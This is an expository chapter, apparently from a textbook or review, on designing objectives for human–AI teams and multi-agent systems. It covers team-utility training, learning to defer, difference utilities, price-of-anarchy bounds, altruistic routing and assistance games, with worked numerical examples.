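Pairing a person with a machine does not reliably improve performance. *ComplLLM* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which human–machine teams did worse, on average, than their better member did alone.

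### The utility of accepting or solving

In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a function for training a machine. The person either accepts the machine's recommendation or ignores it and solves the task alone. The function subtracts β for an error and λ for the effort of solving the task, and a person who solves it is right with probability a.

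| | Final decision correct | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | −β |
| Solve | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

Let q be the machine's confidence, meaning the chance it gives of its recommendation being right. If that figure is accurate, accepting is worth q − (1 − q)β on average, or (1 + β)q − β. Solving is worth (1 + β)a − β − λ. A person who wants the most for the team therefore accepts when

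q ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

With β = 1, λ = 0.5 and a = 1, as in the example of the two robots, the threshold is 0.75 and having the person solve the case is worth 0.5. Making the machine more accurate on a case where its confidence stays below 0.75 doesn't help the team, because the person will ignore the recommendation. A less skilled person should accept more recommendations, so the threshold falls to 0.55 if a is 0.8. A larger penalty for mistakes raises the threshold, to about 0.92 if β is 5 and a is 1.

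Designers usually train a classifier with log-loss, which rewards confidence in the right answer on every case alike. Bansal and colleagues instead trained with the team's expected utility, using two synthetic datasets and four real ones, which covered German loans, American credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital. For each dataset they trained a linear model and a small neural network, and averaged the results over 50 random splits into training and test data. They had no human subjects and used the formula above to simulate the person.

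The clearest gain came on Scenario1, a synthetic dataset built to show the effect. The linear model's expected team utility rose by 0.102, from 0.524 to 0.626, while its accuracy fell from 0.858 to 0.693. On the hospital data, the linear model's expected utility rose by 0.066 with almost no loss of accuracy. Expected utility rose in ten of the twelve combinations of dataset and model.

The training method often made teams worse, and the payoffs that the team would actually have collected fell in nine of the twelve cases. Scenario1 was an exception, with a rise of 0.061 for the linear model, which supports the original point that a less accurate machine can make a better team.

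### Why the expected and realised payoffs came apart

Bansal and colleagues attribute the gap to a known problem in machine learning, that improving the quantity used in training need not improve the one used in evaluation. Much of the gap comes from the formula itself, which scores an accepted recommendation by the probability that the machine gave to the true answer. When the machine is 80% confident, a correct recommendation scores 0.6 and a wrong one scores −0.6, although the team actually earns 1 or loses 1.

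Suppose the machine is 80% confident on each of ten cases and gets eight right. Accepting its answers earns the team an average of 0.6 per case, compared with 0.5 if the person solves them, but the formula values accepting at only 0.36. Training can therefore raise the score by making the machine less confident, so that the person does the work and the team earns less. With these settings, the formula undervalues well-founded confidence between 0.75 and about 0.85.

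This is probably what happened on the credit-risk data. The linear model trained for accuracy had an expected utility of 0.487 and a realised utility of 0.575. After training for the team, both figures were 0.5, the same as for the person alone, because the machine had learned to be uncertain about everything. Judged by realised utility, the more accurate machine's advice seems worth having, since it added 0.075 per case to what the person achieved alone. Bansal and colleagues instead treat such cases as a warning that AI advice may not be worth having.

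The mismatch between expected and realised utility remained when Bansal and colleagues searched exhaustively through linear models with two inputs, so bad luck in training does not explain it. Expected utility rose on all six datasets, but realised utility fell on five. Searching directly for realised utility raised it on four of the six. That search is practical only for tiny models, but a designer can still use realised utility to choose among trained models.

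Training on the team's utility can also fail to start. The usual method makes small changes to the model that improve the score. A new model with random settings is unsure about nearly every case, so the person solves nearly all of them and small changes to the model leave the score at 0.5. Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from the model already trained for accuracy.

### People who don't follow the threshold

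The formula assumes that the person accepts every call above the threshold and none below it. If the soldier accepts only half of the robots' calls above the threshold and studies the pictures for the rest, robot B's team earns 64 points and robot A's earns 60, which halves B's lead. Bansal and colleagues suggest estimating the probability of acceptance from past behaviour and using it in the formula.

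A single probability may not be enough to describe whether people accept a machine's advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams of people who answered questions with two AI helpers. On average, the teams seemed fairly rational. They missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt correct advice, and bad advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, teams missed 64.5% of their chances to adopt correct advice. Whether teams accepted advice depended on who else agreed as well as on how reliable the advice was.

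Reliance may also depend on the machine's earlier advice. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, model people who follow their own judgement when they feel sure. When unsure, they follow the machine more often if it has agreed with them on the cases they felt sure about. A machine that contradicts someone on 30% of those cases is followed on 70% of the others. The model leaves out shared preferences, which may also build trust. Under this model, to be followed more often when people are unsure, the machine has to agree with them on cases where they will ignore its advice, even if they are wrong.

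Amin and colleagues tested this with simulated teams that sorted pictures of dog breeds and everyday objects such as parachutes and petrol pumps. They based the simulated people's accuracy and confidence on a pilot study with real people. A machine trained for accuracy scored 69.9% alone and 69.1% in the team. One trained on the cases people found hard scored 61.0% alone, but its team scored 70.0%. The best team scored 75.1%. It had two machines, one trained to agree with people and one trained to help them, and the more confident machine gave the advice. That pair scored 82.6% without a person, so adding the simulated person lowered the score by more than seven points. The rule about trust was built into the simulation, so the results cannot confirm it.

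A machine's reported confidence can also mislead people. If a machine reports 80% confidence but is right 60% of the time, accepting its answer is worth 0.2 on average and solving the problem oneself is worth 0.5, so a person who follows the threshold loses an average of 0.3 per case. People who notice this may stop using the reported figure. Bansal and colleagues give the example of Tesla drivers who learn to override Autopilot in sun glare. The designer then has to replace the threshold with the driver's own idea of when the machine fails.

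Human skill also varies between cases. *Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) analysed breast cancer data in which 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in 10% of the cases. Suppose a pathologist is right 70% of the time in such a group. With β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the expected utility of solving a case there is −0.1, and the threshold for accepting the machine's answer drops to 0.45. When there are only two possible answers, the machine's confidence in the one it recommends is at least 0.5, so the pathologist should always accept. A threshold based on the pathologist's average skill would lead them to solve some of these cases themselves when accepting would be better.

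Finally, people can check an answer without redoing the whole task. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) defines the cost of using the machine as the sum of the costs of running it, checking its answer, and redoing the work whenever the check finds an error. Suppose a check costs 0.2 and catches every error, running the machine is free, and the other figures stay as before. If the machine is right 80% of the time, accepting its answer unchecked is worth 0.6, solving the task oneself is worth 0.5, and checking is worth 0.7. Checking is the best choice whenever the machine's chance of being right is between 40% and about 87%. A designer may therefore gain more by making answers easier to check than by retraining the machine.

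### Training a machine to ask

In Bansal and colleagues' set-up, the person decides when to step in. Wilder and colleagues gave that decision to the machine, which either answers a case or pays a cost c to get a person's answer. The team's utility is the value of the final answer, minus c if the machine asked. The older approach trains the machine to predict first and works out afterwards when it should ask. Wilder and colleagues trained both abilities together, in one version with

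loss = error of [r × person's answer + (1 − r) × machine's answer] + c × r

where r, between 0 and 1, is how heavily the machine relies on the person for that case. When r is close to 1, the machine's own mistake barely counts, so training concentrates on the cases the machine will handle itself.

In sorting images of galaxies, a related version of joint training cut the total loss by 39% on average for the simplest model but by only about 9% for larger ones. On the cancer slides, the gains averaged about 5% for the simplest model and under 2% for the larger ones. In the group of slides where the pathologists made most of their errors, joint training cut the machine's error rate from 29% to zero. The machine made more errors where the pathologists were almost perfect, which is a good trade for the team. With only 127 slides, the smaller differences are uncertain, but the pattern suggests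 that a model with spare capacity gains less from specialising around a person.

This approach belongs to a field called learning to defer. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues extended it from labelling cases to choosing actions in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023). Much of the early work assumed that the expert who supplied the training data would also answer later cases. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) relaxes this assumption by using a small sample of a new expert's answers to predict the rest.

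Handing a case over entirely can waste information. If the drone has a heat reading and the soldier has heard a voice, a rule that picks one of them to decide discards the other's information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) demonstrates the problem in an artificial task where the person and the machine each see one of two features, and neither can always identify the right class alone. In such cases, the machine should ask for the person's input and combine it with its own.

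The cost c may also change from hour to hour. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats expert review as a queue with limited room, so sending one case to the expert can keep another waiting. In this setup, the system learns whether a language model's answer was right only if an expert reviews it, so a system that rarely sends cases to the expert collects little evidence that it should send more.

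Telling a language model the penalty for asking for help doesn't ensure that it will act on it. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) gave models an expert's accuracy and the penalties for consulting one. Consulting an expert who is right 80% of the time, with a penalty of 0.3 points, gives an expected score of 0.5, so a model with a 60% chance of being right should answer alone. The models asked for help even when this was certain to lose them points.

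### Team objectives for language models

Recent studies with real users confirm that a machine's performance on its own is a poor guide to its team's performance. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people answer mathematics, physics and moral reasoning questions with one of two chatbots from 2024, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Without users, GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher than Llama. With users, the gap was 9 points if they went straight to the chatbot and 5 if they tried the question first. Users sometimes asked ambiguous questions, which hurt both chatbots, but they also caught some of the chatbots' errors, and Llama made more errors than GPT-4o.

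The differences persist among current models, at least with artificial partners. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) placed 19 models in teams with other language models and a scripted troublemaker, and counted only tasks that each model could solve alone. Models of nearly equal general capability differed by up to 11 points as teammates.

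A designer can put the user's effort directly into a language model's reward. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) scored whole conversations by success at the task, plus a rating for engagement, minus a penalty for every token (a word or piece of a word) that the user read or wrote. They capped the penalty so that it could not outweigh the other terms. In a writing study with 201 people, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%.

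The model had learned to ask about unclear requests early, which saves corrections later, but it also asked more unnecessary questions. On a separate test, it asked a question about 53% of ambiguous requests, up from 16% before training, but it answered only 72% of clear requests directly, down from 90%. Each unnecessary question requires effort from the user, but a penalty on length reflects only the few tokens it adds.

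That training used another language model to play the user, and the choice of that model affects how much the assistant improves. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained one assistant with a language model told to act as a user, and another with a model fitted to real users' messages. In a study of 283 people, the first assistant won 51% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, no detectable gain, while the second won 58%. The role-played users were too cooperative and predictable to prepare an assistant for real ones.

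Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to training on the team's result. In their task, people judged whether a person or an AI had written a short text, using pointers from a language model that did not reveal its own verdict. The researchers collected 21,263 human decisions, trained a simulator to predict them, and rewarded the language model when the simulator predicted a correct decision. A small penalty on length kept the pointers short.

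In a randomised test with 1,277 people, those given these pointers decided correctly 63.8% of the time, against about 50% with no help. Training on the explanations people preferred, or on the model's own accuracy, gave no more than 55%. Replacing the human decisions with a language model's also gave 55%, because with the original pointers the language model was right 76% of the time and people only 51%. If the machine judges so much better than its users, telling them its verdict might help the team more than pointers, provided they would believe it.

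How heavily a utility function should penalise the user's effort depends on the task. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (Imai, İnan and Alikhani, 2026) measured effort as the number of tokens a user wrote plus half the number they received. Among travel plans with the same top rating, this measure ranged from 854 to 60,324. Longer sessions tended to produce better summaries of earlier research, but the better chart-making sessions were usually shorter. A fixed penalty per token would push an AI assistant to end the research sessions too soon.

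Some effort is also worth keeping because it leaves the person in charge. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) rewards a coding assistant for increasing the user's ability to make the changes they want, so that it leaves important decisions to the user. This training raised a simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over ordinary fine-tuning. The result needs to be tested with human programmers, because role-played users predicted real ones badly in Suh and colleagues' study.

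## Giving several machines their own utilities

So far only one machine in the town search has made choices that matter. Suppose the commander now has a hundred drones, and each chooses its own site to scan. The team objective, G, is the total value of the sites that at least one drone scans. The designer has to write a utility for every drone, and the obvious choice is G, since any drone that raises G helps the team.

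Researchers call this a team game. It often works badly, partly because the effect of one drone's choices is hard to detect in a large group, and partly because the group can settle into a poor division of the work that no drone can improve by changing its choices alone.

### Telling one machine's effect from the rest

Suppose 100 drones learn by trial and error, and one of them is comparing a choice that always adds 1 to G with a choice that always adds 0. In each round, each of the other 99 drones adds either 0 or 1 with equal probability. Their combined contribution has a standard deviation of about 5, which hides a difference of 1. To reduce the uncertainty in its comparison to half a point, the drone must try each choice about 200 times. In a group of 1,000 drones, it would need about 2,000 tries of each. If its utility counted only its own contribution, it would need one try of each.

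Around 2003, Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, described two properties that a good set of machine utilities should have. The utilities are factored if, whenever one machine changes its action and the others keep theirs, that machine's utility rises exactly when G rises. Learnability measures how clearly a machine can see the effect of its own moves. In simplified form, for two moves and a utility U,

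learnability = |average U after move 1 − average U after move 2| / √(average variance of U for a given move)

In the example, G has a learnability of 1/5. A team game is always factored, but its learnability falls as the team grows. Rewarding each drone with the full value of whatever site it scans is easier to learn from but not factored, because two drones can both be credited with a site that counts only once for the team.

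A difference utility is factored and usually easier to learn from. It has the form

U = G(z) − D(z without i)

where z is everyone's actions together and D is any function that ignores the action of machine i. When machine i switches from one action to another, D stays the same and cancels out, so the change in U equals the change in G. The machine therefore ranks its own options exactly as the team objective does. A well-chosen D also rises and falls with the other machines' contributions, so subtracting it removes much of the noise.

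The simplest D is the value of G if machine i were absent. The Wonderful Life utility generalizes this by subtracting from G the value it would have had if machine i had taken some fixed action, called the clamping parameter, while the others acted as they did. The Aristocrat utility instead subtracts the average of G over all the actions machine i might have taken. If a lone drone can scan a market worth 3 or a school worth 1, its Wonderful Life utilities, with absence as the fixed action, are 3 and 1. If it is equally likely to choose either, its Aristocrat utilities are 1 and −1. Under mild approximations, the Aristocrat utility has the highest learnability of any difference utility, but the average can be hard to compute.

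Tumer and Wolpert tried these utilities on the problem of choosing a set of faulty devices, each with a fixed error, so that the errors cancel out as nearly as possible. Each device had a learning agent that decided whether to include it. With 100 agents, those that received G learned poorly and did worse than a simple search program that kept any random change that helped. Agents with the Aristocrat utility did best, and their advantage over the search program grew with the number of agents, reaching a factor of about twenty with 1,000.

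Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, had 20 agents pack one item each into as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, agents given the Wonderful Life utility used 3.32 bins on average, compared with 7.84 for agents given the team objective. The Wonderful Life runs came within one bin of the best result 72% of the time, and the team-objective runs never did. The agents in both studies used very simple learning rules, so better learners might narrow these gaps. They would still face noise that grows with the size of the team.

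The choice of fixed action matters too, and removing the machine entirely, though a natural baseline, is sometimes a poor one. In another test, simulated people each chose three of four music formats. Wolpert and colleagues compared each person's choice with choosing none, which is close to what an economist would call the person's marginal contribution. Comparing it with choosing all four worked much better. Since people always chose three, a baseline of four is closer to what they did and probably cancels more of the noise.

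Researchers now use the same idea to train teams of language models. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (2026), one model reasons through a mathematics problem and another solves it. A shared reward at the end can encourage one model to contribute little and rely on the other's work. The method instead bases each model's credit on how the pair's result compares with the result when that model is removed. This often improved the pairs' results, especially on the MATH500 benchmark, but the gains varied between models and datasets, perhaps partly because a team of two has little noise from teammates to remove. The two models share one objective, unlike agents that each serve a different user.

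Computing a difference utility means working out what G would have been in a situation that never happened. This is easy for a scanning drone, because it depends only on whether another drone has scanned the same site. It is much harder for a single message in a long conversation between language models. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes a method that estimates how the result would change if a given message were replaced or removed. The method takes more computation as the number of messages and the length of the record grow.

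### Poor equilibria and how to remove them

Suppose there are two drones. Drone 1 can cover site A or site B, each worth 1. Drone 2 can cover site A or a site worth 0. The best plan sends drone 1 to B and drone 2 to A, for a total of 2.

Suppose both drones have the team objective as their utility and start with drone 1 on A and drone 2 on the worthless site. The total is 1. If drone 1 moves to B, the total is still 1, because nobody covers A. If drone 2 moves to A, the total is still 1, because both drones cover the same site. Neither drone can gain by changing only its own choice, so this is an equilibrium, even though its total is half of what the team could achieve.

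The difference utility doesn't help. Drone 1 earns 1 at either site. Drone 2 earns 0 at the worthless site and 0 at A, where its presence adds nothing.

A drone that chose randomly between equally good options might leave this equilibrium, but a small change to the values prevents that. Suppose B is worth 0.9 and the formerly worthless site is worth 0.1. The poor plan is then worth 1.1, and either drone would lower the total to 1.0 by moving alone, although the best plan is worth 1.9.

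Giving each drone half the value of a site they share solves the problem. In the original version, drone 2 now gets 0.5 by joining drone 1 at A, so it moves there. Drone 1 then gets only 0.5 at A and would get 1 at B, so it leaves. The drones reach the best plan, and neither would gain by moving again. The same rule works when the sites are worth 0.9 and 0.1.

This payment rule works because it isn't factored. When drone 2 joins drone 1 at A, drone 2's utility rises but G doesn't. Any factored set of utilities has the same equilibria as the team objective, because a move raises a machine's utility only when it also raises G. To remove a poor equilibrium, a designer therefore has to make at least one machine's ranking differ from the team's in some situations.

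### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy for a problem is the value of the team objective at the worst equilibrium divided by the best possible value. In the example with two drones and the team objective, it is 1/2. For a class of problems, it is the lowest such ratio in the class. If that ratio is 0.6, every equilibrium of every problem in the class achieves at least 60% of the best possible value. Designers care about the class because they often choose the utilities before they know which sites will matter or which machine will be able to reach them.

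Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, studied rules that set what fraction of a site's value each machine gets, depending on how many machines choose that site. They showed how to find the rule with the best guarantee by solving a linear program, a standard and fairly quick kind of calculation. In the second part of the same work, Paccagnan and Marden (2018) gave exact guarantees for covering problems, in which a site counts once however many machines choose it.

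| Machines at a site | Marginal contribution | Equal share | Best rule for very large teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Guarantee for very large teams | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The marginal contribution rule is the difference utility with the machine's absence as the baseline. It guarantees half of the best value, as does the team objective. Equal sharing guarantees n/(2n − 1) of the best value for a team of n machines, which is two thirds for two machines and falls towards one half as the team grows.

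Equal sharing fails when machines crowd onto the same task. Suppose ten drones can each scan either the same market, worth 10, or a house of their own, worth 1. If all ten scan the market, each gets a utility of 1 and none gains by leaving. The team gets 10, but it would get 19 if one drone scanned the market and the other nine scanned their houses. The best rule for a team of ten gives each drone at the crowded market a utility of only about 0.65, so some of them leave.

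For large teams, the best rule's guarantee is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. No central planner with a fast algorithm can guarantee more on every covering problem unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

These guarantees are for the worst possible problem, so Paccagnan and Marden also ran simulations. In 100,000 random problems, ten vehicles each chose between two targets and had an 80% chance of hitting the one they chose. The worst equilibrium under the best rule reached 80% of the best possible value, compared with 74% under equal sharing and 72% under marginal contribution. The corresponding guarantees were 69%, 57% and 56%. In a second simulation, which placed popular files at 100 stations in a mobile network, the best rule also beat equal sharing on average.

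### What the better guarantee costs

Giving each drone half the value of a shared site, which helped in the earlier two-drone example, can also lower the total. Suppose drone 1 can reach only a site worth 1, and drone 2 can choose that site or another worth 0.4. The best plan is for each drone to take its own site, for a total of 1.4. But drone 2 would get a utility of 0.5 from sharing the first site and only 0.4 from covering the second, so it joins drone 1 and the total falls to 1. If each drone's utility were its marginal contribution, drone 2 would get nothing from sharing, and the drones would keep the best plan.

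In *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017) proved that this conflict is unavoidable when each machine knows only the sites it can choose and how many machines are at them. They compared the price of anarchy with the price of stability, which is the value at the best equilibrium divided by the best possible value. A rule that guarantees 1 − 1/e of the best possible value at the worst equilibrium can guarantee no more than that at the best one, and a rule that always keeps the best plan stable can guarantee at most half at the worst.

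Which guarantee matters more depends on how much control the designer has at the start. If a planner can give the drones a good assignment before they set off, the designer should want that assignment to stay stable, and marginal contribution is a sensible choice. If the drones have to reach an equilibrium on their own after a disruption, protection against the worst equilibrium matters more.

Ramaswamy and colleagues showed that this conflict disappears if the machines also know, roughly, the value of the best site that nobody has covered. A rule can then keep the best plan stable and still guarantee 1 − 1/e of that plan's value at the worst equilibrium.

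Letting machines decide in groups also helps. In the first two-drone example, a pair that chose together would switch straight to the best plan. *Collaborative Coalitions in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2023) calculates the benefit for covering problems with 20 machines that all maximise the team objective. The guarantee rises from one half when each machine decides alone to 1 when all 20 can decide together. Larger groups need more communication and must compare many more combinations, which the calculation leaves out.

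### Machines that see only some of the others

All these rules assume that a machine can detect how many others have chosen its site. In a town with jammed radios, some drones won't have this information. Suppose drone 1 can reach only site A, worth 1, and drone 2 can choose A or another site worth 0.99. If drone 2 can't detect drone 1, it goes to A, and the team gets 1 instead of 1.99. Changing the utility a drone gets from a shared site makes no difference, because drone 2 can't tell that it is sharing.

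Singh and Brown (2026), in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games*, proved that this loss is general. In covering problems, if even one machine can't see one of the others, no rule for assigning utilities can guarantee more than half the optimal value, however large the team.

Further losses depend on which machines can see which others. Singh and Brown call a machine blind if it can't see any of the others but some of them can see it. If κ machines in a team of n are blind and the rest can see every machine, the best possible guarantee is the larger of 1/(1 + κ) and 1/n. In a team of 15, that is one half with one blind machine, a third with two and a fifth with four. Marginal contribution achieves this guarantee, so it is the best rule available when some machines are blind, although it is only second best when every machine can see the others.

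The guarantee stays at one half if, in every pair of machines, at least one can see the other, so at most one machine can be blind. A designer with few radio links should probably give every pair a one-way link before adding return links, for example by putting the machines in order and letting each see all those before it.

Designers rarely know in advance which links will fail. *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (Singh, Wesley and Brown, 2025) calculates what happens if they simply use the rule that is best when every machine can see all the others. The calculation used 15 machines and an objective in which each extra machine at a site adds value, but less than the one before. Even when some or all of the machines could no longer see the others, the rule's guarantee stayed close to the best available. This is a numerical result for particular objectives, and nobody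 has proved it in general.

In some tasks, several drones at one site are worth more together than the sum of what each would be worth alone. For these tasks, Singh and Brown proved that setting each machine's utility as if it were alone gives the best possible guarantee, regardless of which machines can see each other. That guarantee may still be poor. If ten drones together are worth a hundred times as much as one, it is only 10%, and better communication can't raise it.

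The results apply only when an equilibrium exists. With some patterns of communication and some rules for assigning utilities, the machines can keep changing their choices forever, and the theorems then can't be used to judge how well the team does.

### When some members are people

A designer can choose a drone's utility but can't make a soldier care about receiving half the value of a site. Suppose a soldier replaces drone 2 and will search A only if no drone is there, otherwise staying at the worthless site. If drone 1 uses a difference utility that treats the soldier's position as fixed, A and B are worth the same to it, so it may stay at A. If its utility includes a forecast of the soldier's response, B is worth more, because the soldier will then search A and the total will be 2. The designer can therefore still get the best plan by changing only drone 1's utility.

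In *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (1996), Brafman and Tennenholtz studied this kind of problem in general. Their teams contain controllable agents, whose behaviour the designer sets, and uncontrollable agents, which the designer can influence only through what the controllable ones do. They imagined a warehouse where robots from several companies share tools and must put each tool back after use. One company programs its robot to save time by leaving tools wherever it finishes with them.

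Their remedy for rational rule-breakers is a credible threat, which never has to be carried out if it works. In their example, two robots that follow the rule get 2 each when they meet. A robot that breaks the rule gets 10 from one that follows it, 8 more than it would get by following the rule. Some of the designer's robots punish rule-breakers by refusing to cooperate, which leaves the rule-breaker with −5, 7 less than it would get by following the rule. If robots meet at random, breaking the rule becomes worse on average than following it only when there are more than eight punishers for every seven robots that simply follow the rule. With 15 robots, the designer would need nine punishers.

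Harsher punishments or a rule that is less tempting to break would reduce the number of punishers needed. But the argument assumes that the other side knows about the threat and calculates correctly. People often do neither, and they may retaliate. Each punishment also gives −5 to both the punisher and the punished. In a small team with one soldier, a machine that deliberately spoils the soldier's results would be hard to justify.

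Brafman and Tennenholtz also considered a controllable agent teaching a learner that repeats whatever has paid off. Teaching is easy if the teacher can always act so that the desired behaviour pays the learner more. It is hopeless when the undesired behaviour pays more whatever the teacher does, for example if it pays 5 or 6, depending on the teacher's action, while the desired behaviour pays 3 or −2.

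Between these cases is one where the learner earns more by not cooperating, whatever the teacher does, but earns 5 when both cooperate and −5 when neither does. No single action by the teacher will get the learner to cooperate, so the teacher has to vary its behaviour as the learner's habits change. Brafman and Tennenholtz calculated the best way to do this when the teacher knows the learner's internal state. A machine can know another program's internal state but can only guess at a person's.

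### Designed vehicles among selfish drivers

Traffic researchers have studied mixed groups in more detail. They divide total travel time in the worst equilibrium by the lowest possible total, so in their work the price of anarchy is at least 1 and higher is worse. *Routing for Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2018) showed that this ratio has no upper limit when human drivers and autonomous vehicles all choose their own fastest route. In one example, selfish routing puts all the vehicles on the same road, although total travel time would be lowest if the two kinds used separate roads.

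Designers could instead make the autonomous vehicles altruistic. In *Altruistic Autonomy*, Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues (2018) reported simulations in which average delay in the best altruistic equilibrium was a quarter of that in the worst selfish one. Some of that gain may have come from reaching a better equilibrium, which selfish vehicles could also have done.

Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, model human drivers who minimise their own travel time and autonomous vehicles that minimise everyone's total. If t(f) is the travel time on a road with traffic f, the altruistic vehicle counts the cost of using that road as

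t(f) + f × t′(f)

The vehicle's utility has two terms, its own travel time and the delay it adds for everyone else on the road. For a vehicle that is tiny compared with the traffic, this is a difference utility, because it measures how much the vehicle's presence adds to total travel time.

Suppose a long road always takes 60 minutes, and a short one takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of vehicles using it. Selfish drivers all take the short road and spend 60 minutes. Now suppose a fifth of the vehicles are altruistic, meaning they also count the delay they add for others. They count the short road as at least 96 minutes (48 for themselves and 48 for the others), so they take the long road. Everyone else now arrives in 48 minutes, and the average falls to 50.4. The lowest possible average is 45, so making a fifth of the vehicles altruistic achieves nearly two thirds of the possible improvement.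 The passengers in those vehicles still spend 60 minutes.

If every vehicle used this cost, the result would be the best possible. Yi and Wei point out that this isn't guaranteed when only some vehicles use it, and they derive conditions under which adding altruistic vehicles shortens, lengthens or doesn't change total travel time. Total travel time can increase because selfish drivers change routes in response to the space that altruistic vehicles leave, and in some networks this adds more delay than the altruism saved.

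Central control of the machines wouldn't solve this, because the difficulty comes from the human drivers. Yi and Wei prove that when congestion delays grow at a steady or increasing rate, a controller routing the whole altruistic fleet reaches the same equilibrium as vehicles deciding separately.

The layout of the roads matters more. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) found that altruistic vehicles help in networks built only by joining roads end to end or side by side, like the two roads above. Real street plans are usually more complex. Yi and Wei cite a proof by Brown and Marden that any incentive scheme designed without knowledge of the network will worsen congestion on some networks if it reduces congestion on others. Before choosing a utility for altruistic vehicles, a designer therefore needs the city's map and an estimate of how its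 drivers will reroute.

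## Learning a teammate's preferences and deciding whether to adopt them

In the town search, the right advice depends on w, the weight the soldier gives to health relative to time. A designer can ask the soldier about w before the mission, but the soldier's choice to use the armour or not at each site also reveals something about it. If the robot learns w from these choices, the designer still has to decide whether the robot should plan with the soldier's weight or its own.

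### The assistance game

Formally, the assistance game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed for a human and a robot has these parts:

- a set of states the world can be in
- a set of actions for each player, and the probability that each pair of actions leads from one state to another
- a set of possible values for θ, the numbers that fix the human's reward function
- a reward that depends on the state, both actions and θ
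- starting probabilities for the state and θ, which both players know
- a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less

Only the human sees θ, which in the town search would be the soldier's w. At each step, both players see the state, act, observe each other's action and receive the same reward. Because that reward depends on the true w, the designer doesn't need to add a separate reward for learning or teaching.

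The robot doesn't need to remember everything the human has done, because there is always a best pair of strategies in which the robot's action depends only on the current state and the probabilities it currently assigns to the possible values of θ. This reduces the game to a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard planning problem in which part of the situation is hidden. These problems are still hard to solve, and in the original method the number of actions to consider grew exponentially with the number of possible values of θ. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed an exponential factor from the computation and relaxed the assumption that the human is perfectly rational.

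A real team may do worse than the best pair of strategies, because that pair requires the two players to coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program the human to follow a strategy.

### Why a good performance can be a poor lesson

Robots that learn from demonstrations usually assume the demonstrator is doing the task as well as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a person can sometimes teach such a robot better by doing the task slightly worse. In their example, a person and a robot make paperclips, each worth θ to the person, and staples, each worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind.

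Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so an expert makes two staples. If the robot started with every θ equally likely, it can infer only that θ is below 0.5, and it acts on the average of that range, 0.25. It makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the person. If the person had made one of each instead, the robot would have estimated θ at 0.5 and made 50 of each, worth 50. The person would have lost 0.02 in the demonstration but gained 4.1 from the robot's work. The best strategy is for the person to make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

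They also compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task, using 500 random reward functions. The expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. In the example they show, the teaching demonstration visited both areas of high reward. Robots that learned from teaching demonstrations did better on every measure. Algorithms produced both kinds of demonstration, so the experiment doesn't show that people teach this way.

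Teaching can also backfire if the robot doesn't recognise it. A soldier with a w of 0.7 might use the armour at a 20% site just to teach the robot that health matters. If the robot treats this as an ordinary, rational choice, it will infer that w is above 0.83 and recommend armour at nearly every site. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies people who use their actions purely as signals to a robot. The robot can learn as fast as possible when person and robot share a code, but the result can be arbitrarily bad if the robot decodes the signals differently.

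### Treating a written reward as evidence

People also reveal their preferences when they write a reward function, even a faulty one. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that a robot should treat the written function as evidence of what the designer wants. They assume that the designer had certain training situations in mind and probably chose a function that works well in them:

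P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is how well a robot following the written reward would do in training, judged by the true reward, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the probability of each possible true reward from the written one. If two possible rewards favour the same behaviour in training, the written reward is no evidence for one over the other, even if they favour different behaviour elsewhere.

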